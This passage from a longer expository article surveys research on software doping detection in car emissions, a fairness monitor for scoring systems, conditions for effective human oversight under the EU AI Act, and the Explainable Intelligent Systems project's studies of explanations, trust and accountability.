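The altered drive could deviate from the NEDC by up to 15 km/h at any moment. The researchers set the permitted difference in emissions to the gap between each car's road limit and the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km.

| Predicted NOx, in mg/km | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 86 | 9 |
| Permitted difference | 88 | 40 |
| Resulting upper limit | 174 | 49 |
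| Worst altered drive found | 182 | 11 |

(The paper also gives the first upper limit as 172, but its other figures fit 174.) According to the predictions, the 2020 car therefore violates robust cleanness. For the 2021 car, 100 searches found nothing suspicious.

The result for the 2020 car is tentative because the predicted emissions exceed the limit by less than 5% and the predictor considers only speed and acceleration. Biewer and colleagues left testing the altered driving profile in a real car for later work. If the real emissions differed from the prediction, they would add the new data to the predictor and search again. Even a confirmed violation would not prove that anyone had cheated, since an honestly designed cleaning system may work poorly under harder acceleration.

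The result also depends on the distances chosen. With a permitted difference of 100 mg/km, the 2020 car would have passed. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns suggest that authorities could set these thresholds in environmental regulations, or that manufacturers could publish them so that buyers can compare cars.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. A driver who follows the official speed profile perfectly but several seconds late may be more than 15 km/h off at some moments, which excludes the drive from the comparison no matter how much the car emits. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) solves this by matching moments that are slightly apart in time. Some versions of the method also require the matched moments to stay in the same order, so that a car cannot pass if its emissions rise where they should fall.

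### From similar drives to similar applicants

The functional definition can also serve as a fairness check. An applicant takes the place of the official test, a slightly different applicant that of the altered drive, and a score that of the emissions. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, a scoring system *P* is fair to a group if, for every applicant *i* in it and every possible applicant *i′*,

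*d*ₒᵤₜ(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i′*)) ≤ *f*(*d*ᵢₙ(*i*, *i′*)).

The second applicant can be hypothetical. If the monitor compared only real applicants, it could detect unfairness only when someone suitable for comparison happened to apply.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar rule in which the permitted difference is always a constant *L* times the distance between the applicants. Biewer and colleagues use an invented hiring system to show why this can be too crude. Two candidates 0.0045 apart receive scores 0.03 apart, which the researchers consider an acceptable small jump. Permitting it requires an *L* of at least 6.7. In a modified system, two candidates 0.031 apart receive scores 0.18 apart, which the researchers consider unfair. But an *L* of 6.7 permits a difference of about 0.21 at that distance, so the modified system passes too. Biewer and colleagues' own *f* permits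 larger differences relative to distance when candidates are very close. It permits 0.037 in the first case and 0.126 in the second, so only the modified system fails.

The monitor starts searching as soon as the system has scored someone. It makes a copy of the applicant's data, changes the copy slightly, gets a score for it and calculates

*F* = *f*(*d*ᵢₙ) − *d*ₒᵤₜ,

which is how much of the permitted difference remains. If the change lowers *F*, the search continues from the new copy. If it raises *F*, the search continues from there only with probability exp(−*β* × increase), and otherwise returns to the previous copy. With *β* = 10, for example, the monitor would accept an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time. These steps in the wrong direction keep the search from getting stuck. When time runs out, the monitor shows the overseer the counterpart with the lowest *F*. The search for altered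 drives works in the same way.

A negative *F* proves that the system has broken the chosen rule, but a positive *F* does not prove that the system is fair, because the search may have missed a counterexample. To make results comparable, the monitor divides *F* by the permitted difference. A result of 1 is the fairest possible, and −1 means that the scores differ by twice the permitted amount. The unfair pair in the hiring example would get about −0.43.

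The paper's main case study is also invented. A university scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme by the rank of their last university, their grades and a test. An employee called Unica has to reject everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. The monitor flags three people:

- Alexa faces rejection, but her counterpart would get through with a university one place lower in the ranking and otherwise identical data. Unica discovers that mostly people of colour attend Alexa's university, which is not true of the other one, and so uncovers possible racial discrimination.
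- John has an average score and his counterpart a much lower one. Unica looks at his file, finds a test result of 13% and rejects him.
- Eugene's top score also looks too high, but he would get through either way.

The example shows how an overseer could use the monitor, but not how many unfair scores the monitor would find in practice.

Choosing *f* is harder here than for cars, where road and laboratory limits offer a starting point. Under the *f* in the hiring example, the permitted difference in scores oddly drops from 0.081 to about 0.041 when the distance between two candidates passes 0.01, so less similar candidates must receive more similar scores. Biewer and colleagues offer this *f* only as an illustration and call the choice of suitable rules an open problem.

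Treating similar people similarly can still be unjust. A system that gradually lowered scores with parents' income would pass, because applicants with nearly the same income would get nearly the same score. The monitor also cannot correct grades that were biased before they reached the system. Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that it detects neither unfairness between groups nor unfairness from outside the system. They suggest keeping its results and checking later whether it flags some groups more often. This would help with sudden jumps in scores but not with the gradual income penalty, which would never trigger a warning.

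### Four conditions for effective oversight

Unica can only help Alexa if she is able and willing to act on the warning. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects in a way that matters.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
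- Self-control: they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce risks, with due regard for everyone affected.

Unica has causal power if she can overrule the score. If the admissions committee routinely ignores her objections, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". The monitor improves her epistemic access but is not sufficient by itself. She recognised the possible discrimination only because she looked into who attends the two universities.

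Self-control would be difficult without the monitor, because 4,096 applications at three minutes each would take about 205 hours, and few people could stay attentive that long. A second role may compromise her intentions, for example if the university also expects her to admit only the candidates with the best scores. Accountability may make her more careful if she has to justify her decisions, but she may stop overruling the system if she has to file a report each time.

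According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. It would therefore be wrong to blame Unica for the outcome if she cannot overrule the system or has no way to recognise an unfair score. This is a useful safeguard against employers who appoint an overseer mainly to have someone to blame.

The conditions are vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of oversight, but this leaves others to decide how much is enough in each case, which is the hardest practical question. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) offers interface designers more concrete advice, based on workshops and research on job design. It argues that satisfying work can encourage fitting intentions, although designers cannot stop an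 overseer who means harm.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

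Sterz and colleagues match the rules on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and those on overruling and stopping the system to causal power and self-control. Awareness of automation bias involves both knowledge and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no equivalent, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. The researchers also criticise Article 14 for not mentioning the system's input. This is a serious gap in Unica's case, because she needs to understand the university ranking to see what went wrong.

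These obligations do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment, now in force, has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include university admissions. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

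### How well overseers detect errors

A law can require oversight, but overseers often miss errors. In their review of earlier research, Sterz and colleagues report that people may rely so heavily on automated systems that they overlook wrong or unfair outputs. Others trust the system too little and overrule it when it is right. Reliable systems make overreliance worse, because it is reasonable to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on oversight, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

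Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker approach the problem through signal detection theory in their paper *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory separates how well people can tell errors from correct outputs (their sensitivity) from how readily they report an error (their response bias). The standard measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of errors that the overseer flags, *F* is the share of correct outputs that she flags, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal distribution.

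Suppose that 96 of Unica's 4,096 scores are unfair and she checks them without the monitor. If she flags 80% of the unfair scores and 5% of the fair ones, she finds 77 unfair scores and raises 200 false alarms. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is about 2.49. If her manager then complains about the false alarms, she may become more cautious and flag only 1% of the fair scores. With the same sensitivity, she now raises 40 false alarms but finds only 54 unfair scores. More training might be the wrong remedy, because her ability to recognise unfairness hasn't changed. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error before they can calculate any of this, which again requires choosing a standard of fairness.

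Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes catch a machine's errors, including a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores. Training can help if it exposes people to system errors in advance. Having overseers form their own opinion before they see the system's output may also help, although people like such systems less.

In another approach, the machine presents a set of possible answers rather than a single one. The set contains the correct answer with a guaranteed minimum probability. If it has only one member, the system uses that answer without human input; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, restricting the choice to this set made the joint decisions more accurate.

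The fairness monitor has not yet been shown to have a comparable benefit. Biewer and colleagues expected it to make overseers more aware of problems, and planned studies in which people make hiring decisions with and without it. Such studies should also count the unfair scores that participants miss among applicants the monitor did not flag, because drawing Unica's attention to three files may leave less of it for the other 4,093.

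## The Explainable Intelligent Systems project: what explanations are for

Hermanns also worked on the Explainable Intelligent Systems project (EIS), which asked who needs explanations of AI systems and what those explanations can achieve.

The idea came from "Ethics for Nerds", which Hermanns, Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz first taught in 2016. In Saarland University's *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, Baum recalls that explainability seemed to matter for many of the demands society makes on AI. It was unclear why, or whether the methods computer scientists were developing could meet those demands.

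The philosopher Lena Kästner led the project. Her colleagues at Saarland University were Hermanns, the philosopher Ulla Wessels, the legal scholar Georg Borges and the psychologist Markus Langer. According to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt ran the Dortmund part with a doctoral candidate. The University of Bayreuth became the third site after appointing Kästner in 2022.

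A Volkswagen Foundation programme on AI and society funded the project. The foundation's *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* records a planning grant of 149,900 euros for April to December 2019. The foundation then awarded a full grant of 1,859,990 euros for May 2021 to May 2024. Saarland University had announced only about 1.5 million euros, but the foundation's figure is more likely to be the final one. Together, the grants total about two million euros, far less than CPEC receives.

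### A model of what explanations do

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected more than 100 publications and listed 29 benefits that researchers expected from explanations. Most of the publications had not tested whether the benefit occurred. For example, 67 asserted or assumed that explanations promote trust, while 11 tested this. Of those 11, two found clear support, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

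The researchers suspected that the field was skipping a step. In their model, a technical method produces information about a system. A particular person then uses it to understand the system better, which helps them get what they want from the system, such as fairness or accountability. Context affects both of the later steps. A doctor in a hurry may learn less from a detailed explanation than from a short one, and people need to understand more when a job is at stake than when they are choosing a film.

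A person may want a system to have a certain property, such as fairness, and may also want to know whether it does. Explanations directly help people find out, but they help make the system fair only if someone uses the new knowledge to change the system or its decisions.

The model covers five classes of people: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide to introduce a system) and regulators. For example, a hypothetical company interviews applicants by video. Software scores the recordings from 0 to 100, and a recruiter invites everyone with at least 60 points.

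An applicant with a stammer scores 54 and wants to know whether the company treated her fairly. She needs information about her own case, in plain language. If she learns that long pauses lowered her score by 12 points, she has good reason to suspect discrimination. This explanation doesn't change her score, but it lets her understand the decision well enough to contest it.

The employer, as the deployer, wants the system to be legal and applicants to accept it. It needs to know, in general terms, how the software scores people. It may also want to keep some of this secret, because applicants who know that pauses lower their scores can practice speaking without pausing. The scores would then be a worse measure of who can do the job. Langer and colleagues describe this as a conflict between transparency and protection against manipulation, and it can arise within a single company.

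A regulator wants to know whether the system disadvantages whole groups and who is accountable if it does. An explanation of one applicant's score is little help with this. If 30% of all applicants reach 60 points but only 10% of those with a speech impairment do, she needs to know how the software treats pauses across thousands of recordings. A developer or another expert may have to examine the system and explain the results to her.

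Researchers can also use the model to find out why an explanation failed. They could ask the regulator to predict how a score would change if the pauses were shorter. If she can't, she needs different information or a different presentation. If she can, and the system is still unfair, a better explanation won't help and the developers have to change the software.

The model is more useful as a checklist than as a theory. Langer and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every influence of context, so the model rarely predicts which explanation will work, and they illustrate it only with hypothetical cases. Its main practical value is in making researchers measure understanding separately, instead of showing people an explanation and asking whether they like the system.

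### Can anyone answer for an AI-supported decision?

The project's philosophers worked out in more detail what accountability requires a person to understand. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black applicant whom a biased hiring system ranks too low.

Baum and colleagues start by assuming that somebody should be responsible for a decision like this. A person who can be blamed has an incentive to be careful, and April should be able to demand an apology from someone. If the system decides alone, the developers or the company might be indirectly responsible. But many people contributed to the system, and perhaps none could have foreseen this error. It may even be the least biased system that anyone could have built. They conclude that a person often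 has to make the final decision.

But putting Herbert in charge is not enough, because he, like Unica, is directly responsible only for what he can know he is doing. Someone who flips a light switch and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the death. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April, but if an accredited system gives him a ranking without an explanation, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her.

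Herbert is worst off when he and the system disagree. Suppose he puts April among the top three applicants and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues add that the system is pointless when it agrees with him, because he would have made the same decision anyway. This claim is too strong, since a second opinion can justify greater confidence even if it doesn't change the decision, but their argument about disagreement doesn't depend on it.

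They propose that the system give reasons, as a human adviser would. It should state which facts counted for and against April, how heavily, and whether one fact cancelled another. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system could report that it would have recommended April without the bribe. But Herbert still wouldn't know whether the bribe had merely made her degree worthless or had also counted against her character. He needs to know this to compare the system's reasoning with his own.

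Baum and colleagues use "reason" in a modest sense, for information that plays a certain role in producing the recommendation. This is their answer to the sceptic's objection that a neural network has no reasons, since it turns numbers into other numbers, and that any reasons it offers may be a plausible story made up afterwards. If the real process is too complicated, a simpler model can imitate the system for applicants similar to April, and the simpler model's reasons can serve as an approximation. People also simplify when they explain their own actions. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend this way of speaking at greater length, starting from the fact that AI systems work so well for us.

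This makes sense of the idea but leaves a practical risk, because two models can rank the same applicants in the same order for different reasons. If the hiring system penalises April's postcode but the simpler model attributes her low rank to her work experience, Herbert will feel well informed and still discriminate. An explanation derived from an explication, as CPEC intends, would reduce this risk but is much harder to produce for a large neural network.

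Baum and colleagues consider reasons often, though not always, the most suitable way to make someone responsible. They also accept that there may be nobody directly responsible for some decisions, for example when a self-driving car has no time to hand over control to a person and drives much more safely than people do.

### Trustworthiness before trust

Companies and governments often want explanations for a different purpose, which is to make people trust AI. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, argue that engineers should aim for trustworthiness instead. Trust is a person's attitude. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if

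- it works properly in that context, and
- the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it.

A judge may trust a racist risk-assessment system, and an elderly driver may distrust an excellent navigation system. Trustworthiness can differ from person to person because of the second condition. For example, a new cancer detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to a doctor who knows nothing about how it works.

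Kästner and colleagues give several reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. Engineers can do little about a user's past experiences or what friends say about AI, but they can make a system work better and supply evidence that it does. A trustworthy system used in court will do less harm than an untrustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it. Trust based on marketing may collapse after the first serious failure. Explanations contribute mainly to the second condition, by giving people good grounds for their beliefs about the system.

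But people can have good grounds for trust without an explanation. Patients reasonably take medicines whose mechanism they don't understand, because trials have shown that they work. A long record of accurate results might make an AI system trustworthy in the same way. Kästner and colleagues can accept this, since they present explanations as only one way to justify a belief. They also count fairness as part of working properly in hiring, and an accuracy record can miss unfairness. Baum and colleagues likewise note that overall statistics may look fine while a system disadvantages a small group. The case for explanations is therefore stronger in hiring than in, say, weather forecasting, where anyone can check the next day whether the forecast was right.

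### What experiments found

Psychologists in the project tested how people react to explanations. In *Spare me the details*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) showed 124 participants a video of an automated job interview. Before the video, some participants received process information, for example that the system would analyse what applicants said and how they said it. Some received a justification for the company using the procedure, some received both, and the rest received neither.

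The justification worked better than the process information, which could even make reactions worse. Neither made the company more attractive than giving no information. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Langer and others, additional information about an automated selection system made it seem more transparent but reduced acceptance.

In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?* (2021), Schlicker, Langer and colleagues turned from hiring to hospital schedules, asking 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that either a person or an automated system had refused their request for time off. Participants received no explanation, one based on treating everyone equally, or one based on what each person deserved. Those given no explanation felt less well informed than the others when the decision-maker was human, but not when it was automated. Perhaps they expected a person, but not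 a machine, to justify a refusal. Participants also found the human fairer in personal treatment and the automated system more consistent.

Both studies were small for their research questions. A comparison with 62 people in each group, as in the interview study, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation and will often miss smaller ones. The participants also watched or imagined the decisions, so they had no job or holiday at stake. The results are good evidence that explanations don't automatically persuade people, but only weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

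Kästner and colleagues suggest why an explanation may fail to increase trust. The person may already trust the system completely or may not understand the explanation. The explanation may also reveal a real problem, in which case lower trust is the right result. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) takes up this last point, treating recognising when not to trust a system as a second use of explanations.

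Kästner and colleagues had called for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) has since combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, so the earlier negative results look more like exceptions than the rule. The correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. To find that out, researchers would have to give people both good and bad systems and measure whether explanations help them tell the two apart.

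### Auditing explanations

User satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation's quality if bad explanations can still be persuasive. In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) propose that auditors examine explanations and that systems which pass could receive a certificate. They see particular advantages in independent auditors, because lawmakers could then require the audit or reward companies for it. The group that wrote the paper included a political scientist and a lawyer in private practice.

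The table applies their four perspectives to the invented video interview.

| Perspective | What auditors examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Whether the system can explain itself, accurately and in a form that adapts to the person, and what this costs in performance | Did pauses really lower the score? |
| Psychological | Whether people can understand and use the explanation, and whether it manipulates them | Does the wording discourage applicants from complaining? |
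| Legal | Data protection, cybersecurity and AI law | May the company analyse voices at all? |
| Ethical | Whether the explanation supports responsible decisions, reveals discrimination and lets people contest the result | Could the recruiter notice that the score penalises a stammer? |

The best argument for a mixed team is that a computer scientist might approve an explanation that is accurate but incomprehensible, while a psychologist might approve one that is easy to understand but false. The proposal is otherwise only a sketch. It sets no threshold for passing and has no rule for resolving conflicts between the perspectives, such as when a more accurate explanation is harder to understand.

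In 2021 Langer and colleagues pointed out that the special rules on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation do not apply if a person reviews the decision. An employer could therefore avoid these rules by having a recruiter check the scores. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

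Article 86 of the AI Act, which was only a proposal in 2021, gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. This right resembles the ethical part of the proposed audit, though there is no sign that legislators took it from the project. Langer and colleagues preferred outside auditors, but the Act generally lets providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance.

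### Work since 2024

Members of the project have continued to publish on its themes. The University of Bayreuth's *Projekte* credits the project with a 2024 paper by Timo Speith and others that extends the demand for explainability from software to hardware. The university also lists a 2026 article by Astrid Schomäcker, Speith, Kästner and others that tries to clarify what AI ethics is and what it is good for.

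In 2025 Schlicker, Baum, Langer and others continued the work on trust by publishing a model of how people assess whether an AI system is trustworthy. People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they rely on cues, such as an explanation, a certificate or a colleague's opinion. They misjudge a system if the cues are misleading, or if they overlook or misread good ones. The model adds to the 2021 argument, which defined trustworthiness but didn't explain how people could recognise it.

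The debate about responsibility has widened beyond the person who makes the final decision. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes liability for past actions, a duty of care for certain tasks, and the obligation to justify what one does. She finds that discussions of AI concentrate on liability and, to some extent, on justification. Herbert's case fits this pattern, since Baum and colleagues ask mainly whether April can blame him, and much less what the developers owe her while the system is in use.

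Baum now leads CERTAIN at DFKI and has turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human aims or values. In *Disentangling AI Alignment* (2025), he argues that researchers use "alignment" for several goals. They may want a system to be safe, ethical or lawful, and may want it to suit one person or a whole society. They may judge only its results, or also how it reaches them. A hiring system that chose the best applicants because of their postcodes would pass a test of results alone, and Herbert would need to know the system's reasons to discover the problem.
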